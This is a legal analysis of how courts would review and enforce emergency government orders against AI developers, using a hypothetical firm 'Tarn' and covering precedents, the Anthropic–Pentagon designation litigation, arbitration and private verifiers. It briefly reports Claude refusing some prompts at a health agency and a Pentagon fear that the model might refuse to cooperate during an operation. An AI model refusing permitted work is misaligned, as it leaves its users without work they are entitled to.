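The main precedent for letting one court review an order's validity while others enforce it is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). During World War II, Congress let federal officials set maximum prices. A seller who thought a price ceiling was unlawful had 60 days to protest to the official in charge, and could then go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals. Only that court and the Supreme Court could consider whether the ceiling was valid, but any federal district court could punish a seller for exceeding it.

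A federal court in Massachusetts convicted Albert Yakus, a meat dealer, of selling beef above the price ceiling. He had never used the protest procedure, and the trial judge would not let him argue that the ceiling was unlawful. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that Congress could let only one court decide whether the ceiling was lawful, as long as sellers had a fair opportunity to be heard there. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected that Congress could not order a court to convict people while forbidding it to consider whether the rule they had broken was lawful.

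The law also prevented the Emergency Court from suspending a price ceiling while it considered a complaint. The majority accepted this too, because Congress could reasonably decide that individual sellers should bear the losses from delay rather than risk wartime inflation. An AI regulator would make a similar argument for keeping its orders in force during review, citing the risk of biological weapons.

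*Yakus* supports the FRONTIER Act's rule on final orders fairly well. Tarn can contest a final order in Washington, so it loses little by being unable to contest it again when the Attorney General sues. The precedent is weaker for a provisional order. Yakus had a chance to go to court and did not take it, but a judge could penalise Tarn for disobedience before any court could hear most of its objections.

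Limiting review to one court would be hardest to defend in criminal cases. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which concerned immigrants prosecuted for returning after deportation, the Supreme Court held that some meaningful review of an official order must be available before the government can use that order to prove a crime. The justices noted that *Yakus* had been a wartime decision and that sellers had been able to get review elsewhere. If the government prosecuted a Tarn engineer for deliberately keeping the model running in the first week, the engineer would have a good argument under *Mendoza-Lopez*. The trial would probably take place outside Washington, because the Constitution normally requires a criminal trial to be held where the crime was committed, so even the FRONTIER Act cannot keep every case in one court.

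Congress softened the price-control law three months after *Yakus* by allowing defendants to ask the trial judge for permission to take their objection to the Emergency Court. A similar rule would suit an AI statute if the developer had to keep the model off while the designated court decided.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) shows how clearly Congress must write if it wants to bar defendants from arguing that an order is invalid. The case involved the Hobbs Act, which gives federal appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of most Federal Communications Commission (FCC) orders. Challengers have 60 days to act, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains.

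A chiropractic clinic sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC announced that the relevant statute did not cover faxes received through an online service. The lower courts thought they had to accept this reading because nobody had challenged it in an appeals court in time. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they did not. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, a district court in an enforcement case must interpret the statute for itself, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

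Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion treated this as the default rule, which Congress can displace by clearly forbidding review in enforcement cases, as it did in the Clean Water Act. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a judge who rejects an agency's order is determining its validity, which the Hobbs Act reserves for the appeals courts. Her reading of the text seems more natural, but a legislature now has to draft with the majority's rule in mind.

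If an AI law merely copied the Hobbs Act, a judge in Texas could decide that "imminent" risk excludes a weakness nobody has exploited, and refuse to enforce Friday's order. A judge in Ohio could accept the Secretary's broader reading on the same day. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by expressly barring parties from contesting a final order in an enforcement action.

### Constitutional claims and the right to a jury

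Some challenges attack the authority that issued an order rather than the order itself. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), a maker of Tasers and police cameras sued to stop a Federal Trade Commission case against its purchase of a rival. Axon argued that the agency's judges were unconstitutionally protected from dismissal and that the agency could not be both prosecutor and judge. The government said Axon had to finish the agency's proceedings before going to an appeals court. All nine justices agreed that Axon could go straight to a district court, because winning later could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding.

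*Axon* interpreted a statute that did not mention such claims, and Congress might be able to restrict them expressly. The FRONTIER Act instead exempts constitutional claims from its one-court rule and allows them in "a court of the United States", not just the one in Washington. Tarn could therefore file a constitutional claim in San Francisco on the day the order arrived, and a judge there who agreed could presumably stop the Secretary from enforcing it. Because such claims could invalidate the whole power, the sponsors could keep them available from the first day but require everyone to bring them in Washington.

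The Seventh Amendment also affects which court can act, because it guarantees a jury in certain civil cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy to pay a $300,000 penalty for fraud after a hearing before one of the agency's own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing a civil penalty for securities fraud is entitled to a jury, so the agency could not impose the penalty itself.

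*Jarkesy* concerns monetary penalties and probably has little effect on an order to stop. An order suspending Tarn-3 is more like an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without juries. *Jarkesy* also doesn't prevent New York and Illinois agencies from imposing fines for missing disclosure statements, because the Seventh Amendment does not apply to state proceedings.

For two years it was unclear how far *Jarkesy* extended. The FCC had fined AT&T and Verizon a total of more than $100 million for letting outsiders obtain customers' location data. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reported that the companies went directly to different appeals courts instead of waiting for the government to sue for the money. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's fine because the FCC had not used a jury, while the Second Circuit upheld Verizon's.

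On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. The SEC's penalties had been enforceable at once, but an FCC fine is only the agency's opinion, with no duty to pay, until the government has sued and a jury has considered the case from the beginning. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the companies had paid in good faith after reading FCC orders to pay, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). The majority declined to decide whether the companies should get their money back.

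An American oversight body can therefore announce a fine without a jury if the fine is not yet binding. Such a fine would put little pressure on Tarn in an emergency, since Tarn could keep selling the model and wait for a trial. The FRONTIER Act is safer because the Attorney General has to seek the civil penalty in court, where Tarn could ask for a jury.

The FCC ruling gives Tarn one new argument, that its jury trial would be incomplete. A jury in an FCC case considers everything afresh, but a jury in Tarn's case could decide only whether Tarn-3 was still running, not whether it had been dangerous. The government would probably win if the order was final, because the penalty is for disobedience and Tarn could already have asked a judge to review the order.

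### One suspension order in three districts

Suppose Congress leaves everything to the ordinary courts. Under the usual rules, people can sue federal officials in their home district as well as in Washington. On Monday, Tarn challenges Friday's order in San Francisco, where it is headquartered. The cloud provider sues in Seattle over lost hosting fees. A drug company that uses Tarn-3 in its research sues in Fort Worth, Texas.

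On Wednesday, the judge in San Francisco reads the testers' transcripts, finds them alarming and refuses to suspend the order. The judge in Seattle does the same on Thursday. On Friday, the judge in Fort Worth decides the risk is not imminent and blocks the order.

How much this matters depends on the remedy. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Texas judge might therefore allow only the drug company to use Tarn-3 again. But the drug company relies on Tarn and the cloud provider to run the model, so they would need permission to switch at least some servers back on.

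The judge could instead postpone the order or set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether that remedy can protect people who are not in the case. If it can, Tarn gets its model back everywhere, even though it lost in San Francisco.

The government has to win all three cases, whereas its opponents need only one. If each judge had a 20 percent chance of blocking the order, and the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would block it is

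1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

or about 49 percent. Judges who see the same evidence will tend to agree, which lowers the figure. But plaintiffs choose where to sue, and will look for a judge with a better than 20 percent chance of agreeing with them.

On 7 April 2023, a federal judge in Amarillo, Texas, suspended the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. The same day, a judge in Spokane, Washington, ordered the agency not to reduce the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court paused the Texas order two weeks later, and in 2024 it ruled that the plaintiffs in that case had no right to sue.

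The government could ask the judge in Fort Worth to transfer the case to San Francisco, where Tarn had filed, but the judge could refuse. Congress has a better solution for many orders that are challenged directly in the appeals courts. If people challenge the same order in different circuits within ten days, a panel of judges picks one of those circuits at random to hear all the cases. That removes the advantage of filing in a friendly court without designating one court to hear challenges to every order.

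If only one designated court could hear challenges to the order, the cloud provider, the drug company and Tarn would all have to sue in Washington, probably before the same judge. If any district court could still enforce the order, the government could ask the judge in Seattle to make the cloud provider comply. That judge would have to treat the order as valid unless the court in Washington had suspended it.

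### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and got opposite results. Neither case involved a safety order. Both statutes at issue are procurement laws, which let the government exclude a supplier from its contracts, according to the legal publication Lawfare. They don't let officials take a model off the market. The cases still show that an ordinary court and a designated court can reach different results when they consider the same events.

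The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk" and that military contractors could do no business with it. On 4 March the company received two letters, each citing a different statute, according to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

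| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Lawsuit filed | 9 March | 9 March |
| Temporary ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no suspension |
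| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic won on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Later position | Permanent injunction still in force after the D.C. Circuit's ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The statutes determined where Anthropic could sue. Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 supply-chain law to the D.C. Circuit, but the older statute named no court, so Anthropic could sue under it in its home district.

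In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not meet the older statute's definition, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, and it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator was still telling Anthropic "we are very close here" on a contract. The court also found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process.

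In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relied on the newer law's broader wording. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not require a hostile motive. It was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, and the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the newer law also required malicious intent.

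The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. The California court found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The D.C. Circuit found no connection between the designation and the company's advocacy, and concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon had skipped required procedures under both laws, but only the D.C. Circuit considered this harmless.

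The courts even differed over what was probably the same incident, in which Claude had refused to answer some prompts at a health agency. The D.C. Circuit saw it as evidence that the model might be unreliable in an operation, while the California court saw it as a problem with the commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix.

Anthropic's victory in California blocked the wider ban on dealings with military contractors, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep the company out of its own contracts. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. That court had reversed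 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A designated court did not prevent the conflict, because Congress had designated it for only one of two overlapping powers. The FRONTIER Act handles this better for imminent catastrophic risks, because section 8 is the only way to restrict a model on that ground. If officials tried to use another law, Tarn would challenge them in the same Washington court.

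### The case for ordinary courts

Ordinary courts are closer to the people whom an order affects. Tarn can afford lawyers in Washington, but the distance might deter a small customer with a good reason to seek an exception. Electronic filing and remote hearings reduce this problem. They do not help the Attorney General enforce an order against the data-centre company in Iowa, so proximity may be a better argument for letting local courts enforce orders than for letting them rule on whether orders are valid.

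A more serious concern is that a single court can fail, as the Commerce Court did. Congress created it in 1910 to review orders against railroads. Critics thought it favoured the railroads, and in 1913 the Senate removed one of its judges for seeking business favours from companies with cases before him. Congress abolished the court that year. The federal district court in Washington is much less fragile because it has 15 full-time judgeships and hears a wide range of cases. It also already has the staff and contempt powers that a new tribunal would lack.

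But the district court in Washington has to follow the D.C. Circuit, so one precedent could shape every challenge to an emergency order. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation in April, it gave little weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were weighing that harm against interference in military decisions during an active conflict, so they might be less deferential to a Secretary of Commerce in peacetime. If they took the same approach, Tarn could not seek a different ruling in another circuit. The Supreme Court would also lose the chance to compare the reasoning of several appeals courts, as it could in the FCC case.

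### The case for one court

The best argument for a single court is that contradictory rulings could leave Tarn-3 running during the appeals. In most areas of law, a year of disagreement between appeals courts is tolerable. AT&T and Verizon's dispute with the government, for example, was over money that could be refunded, but a biological weapon can't be recalled once the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. Supporters of ordinary courts can reply that judges and litigants often avoid conflicting rulings, as when the government and Anthropic agreed to pause an appeal in California until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. But Tarn would have no reason to agree to such a pause if it had just won in Fort Worth.

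Delay is a weaker argument for naming one court. The ordinary court in California gave Anthropic a temporary ruling 17 days after it sued and a main ruling after 171 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 30 and 200 days. This is only one pair of cases, and the losing side in California has an extra level of appeal, but the comparison gives no sign that naming a court leads to faster rulings. Both main rulings also took longer than the 134 days that a provisional order and one final order could last together under the FRONTIER Act. A deadline for the judge would help Tarn more than a choice of court.

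Judges' expertise gives little reason to prefer either option. Judges in Washington know administrative law well, but judges in San Francisco probably see more disputes about software. A judge reviewing Friday's order would mainly ask whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for it, and could appoint a neutral expert to explain the tests. If one court heard every case, its judges would learn more about frontier models, but perhaps not much more, since a country might issue only a handful of emergency orders in a decade.

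For emergency orders, it is probably best to have one court decide whether an order is valid and let any federal district court enforce it. Only the court in Washington could suspend Friday's order, and it would also hear the constitutional claims that the FRONTIER Act lets people bring elsewhere. A judge in Iowa could enforce the order against the local data centre. Arbitration already works in a similar way, since courts in many places can enforce an award but only the courts of one place can annul it.

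For corrective orders, which are less urgent, Congress could let developers sue in any appeals court and use the random draw to choose one court when the same order is challenged in several. Each order would get a single ruling, but no one court would decide them all. The ten-day filing period makes the draw too slow for a model like Tarn-3, which the oversight body wants offline by Saturday.

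## Arbitration-style awards and orders from private verifiers

An arbitration award is a private decision that courts will enforce without asking whether it is correct. Two companies in a dispute choose an arbitrator, usually a lawyer or a technical expert, and agree in advance to accept the result. An oversight body might well want courts to enforce its orders as readily. If Friday's order had the status of an award, a judge in Iowa or Seattle could enforce it without hearing the argument about what Tarn-3 can do.

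### From agreement to judgment

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 sets out the procedure, which starts with a written agreement to arbitrate. Courts enforce that agreement like any other contract, so if Tarn had signed one and then refused to take part, a judge could order it to arbitrate. The arbitrators hear both sides and issue an award, which binds Tarn by contract. Ignoring the award breaches that contract but is not yet contempt of court.

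The winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award, if the agreement allows a court to enter judgment on it. The court must confirm the award unless it finds one of the defects listed in the Act. A confirmed award has the same force as any other judgment, so the winner can seize assets or ask the judge to punish disobedience.

A court can set aside an award only if somebody obtained it by corruption or fraud, if an arbitrator was evidently biased, or if the arbitrators refused to hear important evidence or exceeded their powers. A mistake is not enough. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands "however good, bad, or ugly". The Court had already held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties cannot agree to a fuller review. These limits would be a real loss for Tarn, because a judge reviewing an order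 from the Secretary of Commerce would at least ask whether there was evidence behind it.

More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which covers the enforcement of awards made abroad. A court may refuse to enforce such an award only on the grounds in Article V, which overlap heavily with the American list.

| Defect | Federal Arbitration Act | New York Convention, Article V |
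|---|---|---|
| No valid agreement to arbitrate | Yes, under general contract law | Yes |
| Unfair hearing | Yes | Yes, including lack of proper notice |
| Decision outside the arbitrators' powers | Yes | Yes |
| Biased or wrongly appointed arbitrators | Yes | Yes for wrong appointment; bias usually counts under public policy |
| Award already set aside where the arbitrators made it | Not relevant | Yes |
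| Subject that the law reserves for courts | Only if another statute reserves it | Yes, under the enforcing country's law |
| Conflict with public policy | Narrowly, in court decisions | Yes, under the enforcing country's policy |
| Arbitrators were wrong about the facts | No | No |

The winner can try to enforce the award in any member country, but normally only the courts of the country where the arbitration took place can set it aside. If a court in Singapore refuses to enforce an award made in London, the winner can still try in Toronto. But if a London court annuls the award, most other countries will refuse to enforce it too.

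The division is less clear within the United States. In *Cortez Byrd Chips v. Bill Harbert* (2000), the Supreme Court let parties apply to confirm or set aside an award either where the arbitrators made it or in any district where the parties could have brought an ordinary lawsuit. Tarn might therefore ask a judge in San Francisco to set aside an award made in New York. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the Court held that a federal court cannot hear such an application merely because the underlying dispute involved federal law, so some applications have to go to state courts. An AI statute that borrowed the arbitration procedure would need to name one court for challenges and give all federal courts jurisdiction to enforce awards.

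### Consent by contract

The simplest way for an oversight body to use this procedure is to sign a contract with the developer. Tarn would agree to let an independent panel decide whether a model had to come offline, and to obey the panel's decision. A large customer or an insurer might insist on such a clause before doing business with Tarn. The panel's authority would come from Tarn's agreement, so it would not need a statute giving it public power.

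The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996 already lets federal agencies use binding arbitration if all parties consent, and courts enforce the awards under the Federal Arbitration Act. But the arbitration agreement must state a maximum award. The 1996 law also requires agencies to consider avoiding arbitration for disputes that raise significant policy questions or significantly affect people outside the agreement, and a dispute over Tarn-3 would do both.

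The same law forbids an agency to require consent to arbitration as a condition of a contract or a benefit, so the Commerce Department could not refuse to buy Tarn's services until Tarn agreed to arbitrate. Without such pressure, a developer earning $4 million a day seems to have little reason to give a panel the power to stop its main product. Congress would have to write an exception to let the department require consent.

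### Consent in return for protection or a licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using protection from lawsuits to encourage developers to join private oversight bodies voluntarily. A government commission would license several of these bodies, which would need technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer for injuries or property damage caused by customers who misused its models.

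A developer would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Legislators could also limit the protection to incidents below some size, such as $500 million in property damage.

If Tarn broke the standards, the private body could withdraw Tarn's protection. Ball does not propose arbitration or give the body power to order a model off the market. Whether the loss of protection would make Tarn act depends on how much it fears being sued. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each month that a customer uses Tarn-3 to cause $10 billion in damage for which Tarn would be liable. The protection is then worth about $10 million a month (0.001 × $10 billion), while Tarn-3 brings in about $120 million a month, so Tarn would lose money by taking the model offline to keep its protection.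 Tarn might also have little protection left to lose, because a company that keeps a model online after its own certifier has warned about weapons help is probably already reckless. Losing the certificate would hurt Tarn mainly through its other products, since the certificate covers the whole company, and through its reputation with corporate customers.

The commission's main sanction is stronger but clumsy. It can revoke a negligent private certifier's licence, and every developer that certifier approved then loses protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, because each would be exposed to the others' failures. But a commission might hesitate to punish a bad certifier if that meant exposing several careful companies to lawsuits.

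An arbitration clause would help. As a condition of certification, Tarn could promise to obey a panel's award on whether a model had to come offline. If Tarn refused, the certifier would have a claim that a court could enforce, as well as a reason to withdraw the certificate. The promise would have to bind Tarn even after it left the scheme. Ball wants certifiers to compete for developers, so a company about to lose a case could otherwise move to a rival certifier.

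Requiring developers to consent before they can operate would put more pressure on them. Hadfield observes that registering doctors, lawyers and brokers lets the state take away their privileges when they break professional standards. A registry of frontier models could likewise require each developer to accept awards and suspend the registration of any that refused. The suspended developer would lose its law-abiding customers without anyone going to court.

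### Whether pressured consent counts

American courts are fairly willing to enforce arbitration agreements signed under pressure. Robert Gilmer, a manager at a financial firm, had to register with the New York Stock Exchange to do his job, and the registration form included a promise to arbitrate disputes with his employer. He lost his job at 62 and sued for age discrimination. In *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991), the Supreme Court sent him to arbitration, reasoning that unequal bargaining power alone does not invalidate such a promise. Tarn has its own lawyers, so its complaint would be weaker than Gilmer's.

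European judges have looked more closely at whether people freely agreed to arbitrate. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept the jurisdiction of the Court of Arbitration for Sport in order to compete, and that court upheld her two-year doping ban. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that she had not consented freely, because the alternative was to give up her profession. It allowed compulsory arbitration but required the same guarantees as in an ordinary court, and found that she should have had a public hearing. In the runner Caster Semenya's case in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights added that national judges must review awards from such compulsory arbitration with particular rigour.

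The European approach suits AI oversight better. Light review is fair enough when a developer can refuse the arbitration clause and still sell its models. But if a developer must accept the clause to stay in business, its consent is mostly a formality, and a judge should at least check that the panel had evidence for ordering a shutdown.

### Adjudication without consent

A legislature can require a dispute to go to an adjudicator without the parties' consent. In the following three schemes, a court or regulator gives effect to the decision without retrying the case.

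American pesticide law requires manufacturers to submit safety data before they can register a product. A later manufacturer may rely on an earlier one's data if it offers to pay for them. If the two cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it, and courts can intervene only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that only a federal judge could decide such claims, treating the right to payment as part of a public regulatory programme. The Environmental Protection Agency can cancel the registration of a manufacturer that refuses to pay.

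*Thomas* supports binding arbitration within a licensing system, but the dispute was about how much one company owed another. An award that closed a product line would be a far greater loss to the company, and a court might require broader judicial review than a check for fraud. The Supreme Court has also since taken a less permissive view of adjudication outside the courts, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*.

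In Britain, either side of a construction contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time, under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996. The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply straight away, but can reopen the whole dispute later in court or in arbitration. If it refuses to pay, the winner sues on the decision and asks for summary judgment, which avoids a full trial. The loser's main defences are that the adjudicator had no jurisdiction or was seriously unfair.

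Courts apply this rule even when the result looks absurd. In *Bouygues v. Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator's calculation error awarded a subcontractor about £208,000 when it actually owed about £141,000. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was binding because the adjudicator had answered the right question, though wrongly. It postponed the payment only because the subcontractor was insolvent and would probably never have returned the money. The judges could tolerate the error because a later hearing would correct it. Under an AI law on this model, Tarn would have to switch off Tarn-3 before arguing about the textbooks, and a later hearing could not give back the months it had lost in the market.

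The UK Financial Ombudsman Service comes closest to what an oversight body needs. It decides customers' complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms, based on what is fair and reasonable. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds both sides, and the firm can challenge it only by seeking judicial review. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the ombudsman can award money or direct a firm to take steps to put things right, even steps that a court could not order.

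| | Pesticide data | UK construction | UK Financial Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Manufacturers that seek to share data | Either side, if the other refers a dispute | Regulated firms |
| What the decision can require | Payment | Usually payment | Payment or other action |
| How final it is | Final except for fraud or similar misconduct | Binding until a court or arbitrator decides afresh | Final once the customer accepts, subject to judicial review |
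| What happens if the loser refuses | The agency can cancel its registration | The winner asks a court for summary judgment | A court enforces the payment like its own order, or grants an injunction |

Only the customer can ask for an injunction to enforce an ombudsman's direction. An AI statute would have to give that right to the oversight body, since no single customer of Tarn's would have much reason to sue.

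Statutory decisions of this kind would be easier to obtain than consent-based awards but harder to enforce abroad. The New York Convention applies to awards that rest on a written agreement, so a decision that Parliament or Congress imposed on Tarn without its agreement would not normally qualify.

### Safety, strangers and shutdowns

A dispute can go to arbitration even if its subject is of public importance. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the Supreme Court let arbitrators in Japan decide a claim under American antitrust law, on the understanding that American courts could check the award when somebody tried to enforce it. An arbitration panel could presumably decide whether Tarn had met a safety standard. It could not impose a criminal penalty, and many countries would not let it impose a regulatory fine.

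An award in Tarn's favour is more worrying. In *Eastern Associated Coal v. Mine Workers* (2000), a company dismissed a truck driver who had twice tested positive for marijuana, and an arbitrator conditionally gave him his job back. The Supreme Court enforced the award because no explicit public policy forbade reinstating him. If a panel accepted Tarn's argument about textbooks and let Tarn-3 stay online, a court would probably be just as reluctant to interfere.

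The award would not bind a government agency that was not a party. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's promise to arbitrate did not stop the federal anti-discrimination agency from suing the employer. Unless the agency had agreed to accept the panel's decision, it could still act against Tarn-3 under its own powers. A contract that let Tarn treat a favourable award as final against the oversight body would be a bad bargain.

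This rule makes it harder for the oversight body to bind other companies. The cloud provider that hosts Tarn-3 has not agreed to arbitrate, so an award against Tarn would not normally bind it. The easiest solution is for Tarn's hosting contracts to require each provider to obey awards against Tarn. Otherwise the body would have to wait for a court to turn the award into an injunction, which would also bind anyone who knows of it and helps Tarn disobey.

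Courts enforce awards that order something other than payment. A long-term contract required Yahoo to move its search-advertising business in Taiwan and Hong Kong onto Microsoft's system, but Yahoo stopped the move in 2013. Microsoft went to an emergency arbitrator, who ordered Yahoo to resume the work, and a federal judge in New York confirmed the order the same month. An award ordering Tarn to switch off a model would be no more unusual than this order to change the software behind Yahoo's advertisements.

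The order would have to be specific, though, because a judge can punish disobedience only if it is clear what the company must do. "Stop all customer access by noon on Saturday" would work, but "make Tarn-3 safe" would be too vague. Arbitrators also generally lose their authority once they have issued a final award, so if the panel is supposed to approve Tarn's new safeguards before the model comes back, the agreement has to keep the panel in place until then.

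### What private verifiers can do under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs can demand access to records, staff and systems, but they cannot order a developer to act on their findings.

Suppose Tarn has grown large enough to need an IVO, and on day 0 the IVO concludes that its last favourable report is no longer valid. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the IVO has until day 7 to send Tarn and the Under Secretary a supplemental report with its recommendations. Tarn must say by day 14 what it has done or will do. The IVO must say by day 21 whether that is adequate, and Tarn must send this opinion and its own response to the Under Secretary by day 28. Missing a deadline can cost Tarn $1 million a day, but an unfavourable opinion carries no express penalty.

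Besides referring imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary, the IVO may refer violations of these duties to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have joined the scheme. The Under Secretary can also require a new assessment to check whether a developer has carried out the recommended repairs.

An IVO has good reason to keep making recommendations even if developers ignore them. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safe, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and that the developer's failure to make it was to blame. This should discourage flattering reports, though it may also encourage long lists of recommendations written mainly to protect the IVO.

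The bill directs the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This probably refers to corrections that an IVO must make to its own work, because the clause is in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, and developers have no licence under the bill to lose. A bold official could still read it as permission to make an IVO's recommendations compulsory.

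Tarn could itself make the recommendations binding by promising in its published safety framework to carry out every repair its IVO recommended. The Attorney General could then enforce that promise in court, but few developers are likely to make such a promise.

### The limits on giving public power to private bodies

The Constitution is probably one reason the bill stops at recommendations. A private body may help to govern an industry if it remains subordinate to a public one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this rule to two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that bound smaller competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers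 only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows that light agency supervision of a private body may be enough. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, and a private company calculates the estimates used to set their contributions. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped these estimates. The Supreme Court said this did not matter, because the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

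A private body's orders are open to constitutional challenge if they take effect before the government can review them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It tried to expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities through an expedited procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to succeed in showing that expulsion without prior SEC review was unconstitutional. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but allowed the expedited hearing to continue.

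An IVO order to withdraw Tarn-3 would raise much the same problem. If the order took effect on Saturday and the Under Secretary reviewed it in March, Tarn would have lost most of the model's value before any public official made a decision. Unlike Alpine, Tarn would probably survive, so its case would be somewhat weaker.

Courts disagree about less drastic powers. In 2020 Congress recognised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety. It can investigate, search, fine and sue. The FTC can change the Authority's rules and review its penalties afterwards, but the penalties take effect at once unless somebody grants a stay.

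On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held these enforcement powers unconstitutional. Writing for the court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) explained that later review comes too late, because the private body has by then investigated, charged and punished somebody. Review may never happen, as when one person facing a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban settled before the FTC had ruled. The Authority could also sue for an injunction without involving the FTC.

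The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion on 17 December 2025, according to the State Bar of Michigan. The court found the FTC's review of penalties sufficient, at least where the challengers had to show the law was invalid in every case. It also thought the FTC could require the Authority, by rule, to get permission before acting. Duncan answered that an agency cannot use a rule to rearrange powers that Congress has assigned by statute. The Congressional Research Service listed both sides' petitions to the Supreme Court as pending in September.

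The Fifth Circuit's reading of this statute seems better, but an AI law could avoid the dispute by stating the approval requirement in its text.

| Power given to an IVO | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| Recommend a repair, which the developer must answer | Lawful |
| Propose an order that takes effect when the Under Secretary approves it | Probably lawful, even if approval is almost automatic |
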